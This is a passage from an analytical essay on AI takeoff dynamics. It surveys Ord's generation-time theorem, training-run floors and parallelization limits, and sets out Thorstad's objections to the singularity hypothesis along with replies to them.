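Moravec and Solomonoff used differential equations, as most models of takeoff still do. In these equations, an improvement starts to produce further improvements immediately. Ord argues that this hides the most important variable, the time each generation takes, because an AI system contributes nothing to its successor until it has been built and is running. He compares the process to audio feedback, in which a microphone picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps, but the steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the noise well enough. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

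The simplest way to include the steps is to give them all the same length. Capability after the next round is then capability now plus some gain that depends on it:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Suppose that $f(A) = A^2$, that capability starts at 1, and that the unit of time is a year. In the continuous version, capability becomes infinite after exactly one year. In the version with yearly steps, it has only doubled by then. It reaches 6, 42 and 1,806 in the next three years, and about 3.3 million after five. Growth this fast overtakes every exponential, but capability is finite at every date. Larger gains would not change this, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount.

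Ord then lets the steps change in length. Call the generation time of the $n$-th round $T_n$ and the capability it adds $\Delta A_n$. His theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the condition on gains the boundlessness condition. The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never passes a certain level, however many generations there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date and take capability past every level.

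Both conditions must hold. Chalmers's machines, each 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as the last, satisfy both. If the gains halve each time instead, the machines still complete infinitely many rounds in four years, but their capability levels off. Enormous gains are not enough either if the rounds shorten too slowly. The gains can shrink as long as their total is unlimited, as it is when they are 1, then a half, then a third, and so on.

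Two examples from Ord show how sharp the boundary is. A loop whose $n$-th round takes $1/n$ of the first round's time is not singular, even if each round multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$. But if the $n$-th round takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of that time, which is very slightly less, the loop is singular even when that round adds only $1/n$ to capability.

Suppose both loops start with a capability of 1 and a first round of one year. After about 25 months, each has completed four rounds. The multiplying loop has reached a number with 620 digits, while the adding loop has reached about 3. The adding loop is the one that goes to infinity, but it takes roughly a hundred years to do so. The theorem therefore establishes whether a model contains an infinity, but not whether a takeoff would be rapid.

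The theorem has one advantage over Chalmers's proportionality thesis: it depends less on the choice of scale. If a measure of capability goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But other changes of scale remove the infinity. For example, as a system approached perfect reliability, the time it works between mistakes would go to infinity, while its percentage of right answers would rise only to 100%.

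### Growth can accelerate without shorter generations

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) already distinguished growth that becomes infinite in finite time from growth that is faster than exponential but never does. In continuous equations, the second kind occurs only in a narrow range of cases between exponential and singular growth. Ord shows that it becomes the normal case once each generation takes time. Super-exponential growth then requires only that gains rise more than proportionally with capability, even if the generation time never changes.

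He gives the example of a system that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, with each cycle still taking a month, capability would rise about 310-fold. That would be a rapid takeoff by most standards, but capability would remain finite. Somebody used to the power-law equation, where all super-exponential growth is singular, might take the first few months as the beginning of singular growth.

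Forecasters often track how long capability takes to double, which depends on both the size of the gains and the length of each generation. In the example just given, the doubling time keeps falling and would approach zero, although the generation time is constant. A falling doubling time is good evidence of super-exponential growth, but not of singular growth. A run of measurements cannot establish whether growth is singular either, because the theorem's conditions apply to an entire infinite series. For example, generation times that have fallen ten times in a row may then stop falling.

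### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks generation times will probably stop shrinking. Some part of each loop is likely to need a minimum amount of time, in which case the Zeno condition fails.

Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each later round is 10% shorter. Without a limit, infinitely many rounds would fit into 120 months. Now suppose rounds have a floor of three months. The fourteenth round takes just over three months, and every later round takes exactly three. The first 14 rounds take about 93 months, and after that there are four rounds a year. If every round improves capability by 50%, the yearly growth rate rises from 50% at the beginning to about 400% at the floor, where it stays. The table compares this with other floors.

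| Shortest possible round | Rounds before the floor | Months to reach it | Growth per year afterwards | Capability at month 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 63 | 2.25-fold | about 660 times the start |
| 3 months | 14 | 93 | 5-fold | about 11,000 times |
| 1 month | 24 | 110 | 130-fold | about 650,000 times |
| None | never reached | – | – | infinite |

*A 12-month round that shortens by 10% each time, with a gain of 50% per round.*

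The floor turns singular growth into exponential growth, but the exponential can be very steep. Ord expects something like this, in four phases that he numbers from 0:

- Phase 0: people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they can manage.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
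- Phase 2: the generation time has reached its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- Phase 3: capability approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

The phases assume that each round multiplies capability by the same factor until the ceiling is near. Ord says the least in support of this assumption. The ceiling may be lower than the highest possible intelligence. Even the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and a different kind of program may be able to do far more than the best neural network on the same chip. Training data may also lack what a system needs to learn certain skills.

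How rapid such a takeoff is depends on the size of the gains and on which phase it begins in. If each round increases capability by 50%, a hundredfold improvement takes 12 rounds. Those rounds take a little over seven years starting from the 12-month cycle in the example, or three years starting at the three-month floor. For a hundredfold improvement within one year at that floor, each of the four rounds would have to more than triple capability. A three-month floor therefore allows a takeoff over a few years with modest gains, but a takeoff over a few months would need very large gains in each generation.

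A takeoff can also be rapid without accelerating after the start. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and kept it at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, so a transition that would have taken people 20 years would take two. In the interview that 80,000 Hours (2026) summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he finds it credible, and that even a temporary speed-up would be dangerous.

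### Training runs

The training run is the most obvious candidate for the floor. It is the last part of a generation and usually not the longest. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that it took about three months, at a time when companies were releasing new frontier models every one to two years. If a generation takes 12 months and the other nine consist of thinking, researchers who think ten times as fast shorten the generation to 3.9 months. Thinking a hundred times as fast shortens it to 3.1 months, so almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold gain.

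Training runs do not have to last three months, however. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, found that frontier training runs have been getting longer since 2020, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It estimated that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate $g$, the effective compute of a run of length $L$ that has to end on a given date is proportional to $Le^{-gL}$, which is greatest when $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI puts the yearly improvement at threefold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, which makes $g$ about 1.4 a year and the best length 8.6 months.

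The same formula suggests that if algorithms improved ten times as fast during a takeoff, the longest run worth doing would be about one month, because a system that took longer to train would be out of date when it was finished. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to shorten their runs, and they would do so by using some of the efficiency gains to save time instead of to make the next system more capable. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for capability.

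The retraining analysis uses this trade to estimate the delay. Its central assumption is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If each generation also has to be trained from scratch, training must become twice as fast too, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. The proportional delay is larger if progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly, because retraining still adds one doubling even when only one would have been needed.

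A spreadsheet model in the same analysis gives much longer delays. It starts when AI research becomes fully automated, with software progress at about ten times its present speed, and tracks capability until it becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
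| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

*Time to infinite capability in Forethought's model. The bottom row also assumes faster progress at the start.*

The results differ because the 20% figure assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so training is already quick when automation is complete. The spreadsheet assumes a 100-day run and automation that arrives too suddenly for developers to adjust. Forethought concludes that retraining would not prevent an explosion but would make one in under ten months unlikely, unless runs already take a month or less or developers can improve systems without retraining them. It describes the work as a rough research note, so the figures are tentative.

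Growth in the spreadsheet can reach infinity in the last two columns because retraining is continuous and a training run has no minimum length. By Ord's theorem, a minimum of even a week would prevent this. The number of months is therefore better read as the time until growth becomes extremely fast. How fast it can get would depend on the minimum length, which the model leaves out.

A floor does seem likely, because training is partly sequential. Each adjustment to the system starts from the result of the previous one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that more computers allow more sequences to run side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a single sequence. The efficiency gains in Eth and Davidson's example shorten a run only to the extent that they remove sequential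 steps or the developer can spread the remaining work over many chips.

### Ways round the floor, and other floors

Developers can also improve a system without repeating pretraining, the long main phase of training. They can adjust the same pretrained system many times through post-training, a much shorter phase that gives it particular skills and habits. They can also improve its scaffolding, the ordinary software that supplies the system with tools and feeds its output back to it, or make it run faster by storing its numbers less precisely. Eth and Davidson note that a system that did a month's thinking every day could speed up later software progress considerably.

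Ord describes self-improvement loops that take seconds (redesigning a scaffold), months (improving pretraining) or decades (replacing the machines that print the finest patterns on chips). He expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. An AI system could redesign its scaffolding every few seconds, but it is hard to believe that this alone would make it superintelligent. Post-training is more promising because it changes the system itself, and monthly rounds could bring most of the speed of the one-month row in the table above. That would work only as long as each round still produced a substantial gain, which cannot be inferred from speed alone.

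Experiments may limit the pace as much as training runs do. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step in a long process of exploration, during which a company tests ideas at various scales, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Faster thinkers can plan these experiments sooner and waste fewer of them, but they still have to wait for a result before choosing the next experiment. If three of the nine months before the training run in the earlier example are spent waiting for results, each generation takes at least six months, and faster thinking can at most double the pace.

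The original speed explosion, the hardware loop of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, has the longest minimum time per round, because each round produces a new kind of chip and chip factories take years to build. Speed could still matter to a takeoff, since software can make existing chips do more. But the gains would then have to come mostly from software, where rounds are shorter and nobody has found a doubling trend as long or as regular as Moore's law. A legal waiting period between generations would also impose a minimum time, and people could choose its length.

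### More researchers instead of faster ones

Solomonoff's model depends on the number of researchers rather than on how fast each one thinks. It assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computing gets cheaper. That may be true for a few thousand people, but it is much harder to believe for the millions of AI copies that a large company could run.

Trammell uses the example of a robot factory whose owner wants it to produce robots more cheaply to explain the difficulty. Productivity will not double in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the project. Somebody has to find a possible improvement, implement it, test it, and use the results to look for the next one. More engineers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results, because two teams that make the same discovery achieve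 no more than one team would.

Standard growth models partly allow for this, since doubling the number of researchers can less than double the pace of progress. But in these models, enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a limit that depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever allows people or AI systems to split up research, coordinate it and put it back together. A good simulator of the factory floor would count, as would the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents. The effective amount of research is then the smaller of the research effort available and the research effort that current methods can use at once.

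In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the usable amount of research labour grows. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the conventional models are right. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential progress, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. We cannot tell from past progress which case applies, because research labour was usually scarce enough that the limit on using it did not matter.

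Unlike human researchers, copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He remarks that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. Developers may eventually be able to make copies that think differently.

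Solomonoff added a more optimistic view of this to his paper as an afterthought. He thought a machine with $n$ times the capacity of a human mind would achieve much more than $n$ times as much, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists must communicate through speech and writing. He wrote that two experts are better "in the same head" than in the same room. This argument applies to one large mind. A million separate copies exchanging messages would be closer to the two experts in the same room, although the copies would communicate very quickly.

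*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% is a chain of insights, each of which depends on the one before. Under that assumption, adding AI agents can make the whole at most about ten times as fast. This limit doesn't apply to making the agents faster. An agent that thinks ten times as fast also gets through the chain of insights ten times as fast, until it has to wait for an experiment. A developer that could use its chips to run either ten copies of a system or one copy at ten times the speed would therefore often do better with the single fast copy.

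There is little direct evidence on how well AI research can be divided among agents working in parallel. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten AI agents worked in parallel on improving how models are trained and shared their results. They completed 18 trials an hour, about 80% of the ideal tenfold increase over one agent. But eight times as many trials need not bring eight times the improvement. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time, and looking for the size at which new members mostly repeat what others have done. Researchers would also have to separate that effect from the tendency of any problem to get harder once the easy improvements are gone.

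## Thorstad's case against the intelligence explosion

The commentators on Chalmers's paper said little about whether the gains from self-improvement would shrink. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made shrinking gains his main objection to the intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes how fast and how far they would improve after that.

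### How much growth, and for how long

Thorstad takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from the editors of a 2012 anthology. It is the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. It grows exponentially or hyperbolically until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and in control of human destiny. He takes the size of the gap from the hypothesis's supporters. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and Chalmers compares the gap to the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human.

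The definition has no deadline, although the Global Priorities Institute's summary adds one of months or, at most, years. Without a deadline, the growth rate matters a great deal. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years would take 20 years. Most supporters therefore rely on hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

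Thorstad also insists that the growth must be sustained. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, which looked explosive, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. A reader commenting on a forum summary of his working paper asked why an intelligence explosion would need to last more than a few days if, by then, people were no longer the most intelligent agents in the world. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. This reply is faithful to his definition but doesn't answer the reader's point, since people might lose control to machines that were only ten times as capable as they are, or just very numerous.

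### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence for it. So it is not enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out.

This reason affects how much evidence the other side has to produce, not the gains per generation or the speed of the machines, and Thorstad's conclusion relies on it heavily. In the abstract of his working paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", but in the published abstract he called them "undersupported". An undersupported claim may still be true, so he needs the low starting probability to conclude, as he does, that the hypothesis is probably false.

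Some readers reject that starting point. One commenter on the same forum post cited research suggesting that world economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run, so a further acceleration would continue an old pattern. I would not put much weight on that pattern, because it took thousands of years to emerge and the question is what AI will do within a few years. But the burden of proof also depends on the size of the claim. Inputs to AI have been growing about tenfold a year, so rapid growth is normal in this field. A claim that AI will become ten times as capable within three years needs much less support than a claim that it will become a thousand times as intelligent and keep accelerating.

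### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. American drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

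Thorstad's most relevant example is the computer chip. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it. He makes an exception for the part of the decline in research productivity that occurs because people have to learn more and more before they can contribute, since machines would be better at learning.

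Genewein and colleagues reply that an 18-fold increase in researchers could happen much faster when the researchers are software. Training that many more people took decades. A company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a little over a year of growth would provide the increase at no extra cost. They conclude that the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly, though their argument doesn't cover experiments, just thinking.

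Bloom's figures can be used to estimate how much the rising difficulty would matter. Moore's law held for about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so on these figures each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that each doubling of chip performance also doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling then needs 14% more work but has twice as many researchers, so it takes 43% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many would take about 4.7 years in total, compared with four years in Yudkowsky's original calculation, where the difficulty never rises.

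Diminishing returns of this size delay the loop but don't stop it. Thorstad is right that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles, but growth in the workforce compounds too. The loop slows down only if the difficulty of research rises faster than the supply of research labour. The chip data don't show whether that is true of AI software, and the 4.7-year figure excludes the time it takes to build factories.

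The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. So does the default case in the most direct reply to Thorstad, *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025). In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini defended the assumption with an imaginary engineer called Ava, who works at a leading AI company. If the company hires more engineers, each new recruit is on average worse than the last, whereas copies of Ava would all be as good as Ava. A critic agreed about the first few copies but predicted that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would become a "groupthink factory" with one set of blind spots. This objection doesn't undermine the whole argument, because the workforce in the chip example could become far less efficient as it grows and still outpace a 14% rise in difficulty.

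### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad argues, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, that a process with many parts can be no faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. He expects bottlenecks in software, because people have long worked on search algorithms and neural networks and may be close to the best achievable performance, and in hardware, because mines, factories and power stations take time to build.

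This objection about speed is strong against singular growth, because a fixed minimum time for any necessary step is enough to prevent an infinity, as Ord's theorem implies. It is much weaker against a rapid takeoff, for which even a tenfold speed-up could be enough. If only a hundredth of the work can't be sped up, the overall speed-up can still approach a hundredfold. Thorstad writes that it is not plausible for every process to become thousands of times more efficient overnight, but few people who expect a takeoff over several years need to assume that.

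There is also evidence against Thorstad's suggestion that the algorithms are nearly as good as they can be. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, twice the rate they use themselves. The price of reaching a fixed score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers explain part of that fall, and neither the efficiency gains nor the price declines have to continue. But software that was close to its limit would not have improved this much.

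Physical constraints are a related reason for doubt. Packing more transistors into a chip takes more energy and produces more heat. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad infers that any way of improving AI will eventually run into similar limits. His examples all come from hardware, so they apply most directly to the speed explosion that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky described. They apply less to software that makes better use of existing chips, although Genewein and colleagues note that moving data between chips can become the main constraint as models grow.

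The word "eventually" also doesn't specify when physical limits would take effect. They would prevent a rapid takeoff only if they took effect before AI was far beyond human level. If they took effect later, they would determine where the takeoff ended. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and that growth in finite systems usually ends in an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows at what point automated AI research will start to level off.

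### Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs

Thorstad's last reason is that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose at best linearly. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in that time, which he thinks many readers will find hard to believe.

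It is hard to disagree with Thorstad about the 33 million. His argument from performance is less secure because, as with the proportionality thesis, whether a gain is linear or exponential depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A program that gains 400 rating points every few years therefore improves linearly in its rating but exponentially in its odds. Thorstad challenges his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential gains. The odds are such a measure, although it would be strange to call a program a hundred times as intelligent because it wins a hundred times as often.

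Thorstad anticipates an appeal to scaling laws, which predict how a model's errors fall as its developer adds computing power, data and parameters. In the leading versions, errors fall as a power of these inputs, which he observes is too slow even for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. But a small drop in errors can determine whether a system finishes a research task or fails halfway through, so the rate at which errors fall doesn't establish how fast research ability grows.

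If Thorstad is right about the inputs, each generation will be only slightly more intelligent than the last, however much hardware it has. That would weaken the mechanism of smarter designers, but it would not affect other uses of the same hardware. A company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many copies of a system even if none of them becomes smarter. Kirk-Giannini made this point when a critic objected that AI needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. He replied that accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison, because a duplicate researcher works on a different task. Genewein and colleagues go further and find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence.

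### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad calls Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person the observational argument. It rests on a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anybody had used up the easy discoveries. It also treats intelligence and the ability to design as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer. If the comparison covers only design ability, it is not obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These objections remove most of Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis, but they don't show that the thesis is false, since they give no evidence that gains shrink rather than stay steady.

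Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* has more parts. He calls the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for its quality, optimisation power. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimisation power it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. It follows that

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

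An intelligence explosion occurs if optimisation power stays high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough. Rivalry could raise optimisation power, since companies that fear falling behind spend more on research, but it would not make AI systems any easier to improve.

Thorstad examines five reasons that Bostrom gives for expecting low recalcitrance and finds three of them plausible but too weak. Engineers could quickly simplify the first emulation of a human brain, but Bostrom himself expects those improvements to run into diminishing returns. A system could absorb the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. Developers could also add hardware, but this again raises the problem that added inputs yield slow gains. The other two reasons are that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system's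 general reasoning might become good enough to take over its own improvement. Thorstad regards both as restatements of the hypothesis. He seems to dismiss the library argument too quickly, because no single person has read it all, and one mind that had might notice connections that its readers have missed, though this is a reason to expect one large gain rather than a long series of them.

The model with the infinity at 18 months depends on how recalcitrance changes. Let $I$ be the system's intelligence, starting at 1 when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everybody else together. Bostrom has the system's contribution rise in proportion to $I$ and recalcitrance fall in proportion to $1/I$. This equation reproduces his figures:

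$$\frac{dI}{dt} = g\,I\,(1 + I)$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate that would double intelligence every 18 months if only the outside researchers were working. The table gives the results for other assumptions about recalcitrance, with the same starting conditions.

| Recalcitrance, each time intelligence doubles | Time to double | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | 18 months |
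| Falls by 43% | 8 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13 years |
| Doubles | 15 months | 16 years | about 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes between 7.5 and 15 months in every row, but the time to a thousandfold gain ranges from a year and a half to two thousand years. Observing a system's first doubling would therefore reveal very little about its tenth, which is the best reason to accept Thorstad's complaint about local evidence.

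Bostrom defended the halving of recalcitrance by appeal to history. He supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance fell as capacity rose. Thorstad replies that the effort rose 18-fold and that computing capacity is not intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth.

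The two corrections have very different effects. Recalcitrance measures the effort per *unit* of capacity, not per doubling. Each doubling of chip performance took 14% more effort than the last but also added twice as many units, so the effort per unit fell by about 43%. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes 23 months instead of 18 (second row of the table). Bloom's result on its own therefore does little to weaken Bostrom's model, and Thorstad's conclusion depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

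If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of hardware capacity, then each doubling of capacity has added the same amount of intelligence but taken more effort than the last, so recalcitrance has been rising. But on that scale there is no longer a reason to assume that a system with twice the intelligence does only twice as much research. Raising its score from 10 to 20 might take a thousand times the hardware, which could run a thousand times as many copies. Bostrom's assumption about optimisation power and Thorstad's about recalcitrance both depend on how one measures intelligence, and neither has a measure. A model that tracks research labour and software efficiency avoids this problem, because researchers can at least estimate both.

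### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A person who grew up without other people would not acquire most of the abilities we think of as human intelligence, because much of what people can do relies on language, tools and written knowledge. A machine with a better brain would therefore soon be limited more by its circumstances than by its design. Chollet added that science already improves itself by producing tools for further research, and that its progress looks roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

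This is a good argument against a lone machine that rewrites its own code until it becomes superintelligent. It is weaker against a company where many AI systems improve the environment they share. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a form of recursive self-improvement and compare it to human culture. AI systems produce software, proofs, simulators and notes that save other systems effort, and developers can train the next generation on these outputs. The comparison with science is also weaker than it looks, because how linear scientific progress appears depends on what one counts.

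Feedback from the environment is still a constraint, however. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can improve by learning from its own output only if something independent of the system determines what counts as success. A program that plays chess against itself has the rules of the game, and a program that writes proofs can use a proof checker. Learning this way is harder for a system whose standard of success also has to improve, because it may come to treat agreement with itself as evidence that it is right. AI research has some independent standards, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, but there is no obvious test for general intelligence far beyond the human level. If developers can't find one, each generation's gains may shrink or be illusory.

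When an AI system needs feedback from the physical world, waiting for that feedback limits how fast it can improve. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. An AI system may propose a new physical law in seconds, but faster thinking does not speed up chemical reactions or the growth of organisms, and no simulation is accurate enough to replace them all. The researchers suggest that if progress beyond human level requires new concepts drawn from observation, intelligence might grow at the pace of empirical science instead of the pace of computing. The bottleneck would constrain a software-only takeoff less, at least until further progress required a concept that existing data could not supply.

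### The record up to the end of 2025

Thorstad's reasons are mostly about what to expect. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi also argued from past results. Sixty years after Good's paper, no system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Experiments attempting it had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. People had conceived every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025, and even models that reasoned at length before answering did so within a framework people had designed.

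El Louadi supports this with two trends, neither of which is very persuasive. The first is a smooth curve of AI progress from 2012 to 2025 that shows no sudden acceleration. El Louadi calculated the curve by putting the growth in computing power into a scaling law, not by measuring performance, so it could not have shown an acceleration from better ideas. The second trend is that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on a widely used test of academic knowledge fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But the test has a maximum score of 100, so the gains had to shrink as models approached it.

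The absence of sustained self-improvement is better evidence, but it counts mainly against predictions of an explosion while humans still did most of the research. People who expect a takeoff once AI does nearly all of the research would also have predicted ordinary progress up to 2025. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) refers to systems that became better at making improvements over a few generations. It leaves open whether such gains compound, and notes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner. Each new system may also take more resources to check.

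### Whether a weaker hypothesis survives

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend two versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the strong version is more plausible than its critics allow, and offer a growth model and evidence from machine learning. They argue that the weak version has much better support, faces weaker objections and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the similar position that, although the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, it is credible that recursive self-improvement will quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

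Thorstad does not accept this reply. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he described the weak hypothesis as the claim that AI will improve, but not necessarily at an accelerating rate or to a level orders of magnitude beyond people. He called it "an entirely different claim" and accused its defenders of using the word "weak" to back away from what earlier writers had said. He is right that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom claimed more, and that an argument for the weak hypothesis is not enough to defend their claims.

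But a takeoff that lasts a few years could happen even if the hypothesis Thorstad defines is false. In the third row of the table above, recalcitrance never falls and growth never becomes hyperbolic, yet the system becomes ten times as intelligent in less than four years. Ord's example, in which research speeds up tenfold and then stays at that pace, doesn't depend on the hypothesis either. Thorstad's objections about difficulty, bottlenecks and slow gains from inputs all apply to such cases, but he would have to show that progress would slow down early, and his evidence mostly shows that it would slow down at some point.

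Thorstad explains in his paper why the difference between the two versions matters. Bostrom's argument that a single project could come to dominate the world relies on a takeoff too short for any competitor to catch up. A slower takeoff would give other projects more time to compete and people more time to learn about the systems and respond. Thorstad thinks that anyone who gives up the strong hypothesis has to argue separately that AI could still seize that much power. A takeoff of three or four years falls between these cases, because rivals would have time to react but legislatures might not.

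In the interview, Thorstad declined to forecast how fast AI would progress, and noted that sceptics had embarrassed themselves by naming things AI would never do and seeing it do them six months later. He also acknowledged that other researchers had built models that support the opposite conclusion, and mentioned one from Epoch AI. These models deserve more attention than he gave them there, because several of them produce an explosion when AI supplies enough of the research labour, even though they assume that ideas get harder to find.

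## A software-only model: research labour against diminishing returns

Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, which is the core of Thorstad's objection. But if AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI enlarges the research workforce. Eth and Davidson compare the strength of these two effects in their 2025 analysis of a software intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues restate the equation behind their analysis. The model holds the stock of chips fixed, so any acceleration must come from software.

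### Labour, difficulty and the threshold

Software quality, $A$, is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of compute. When $A$ doubles, the same chips do work that used to need twice as many. Effective research labour, $E$, is the number of human researchers who would get as much done as all the people and AI systems doing AI research. Software then improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

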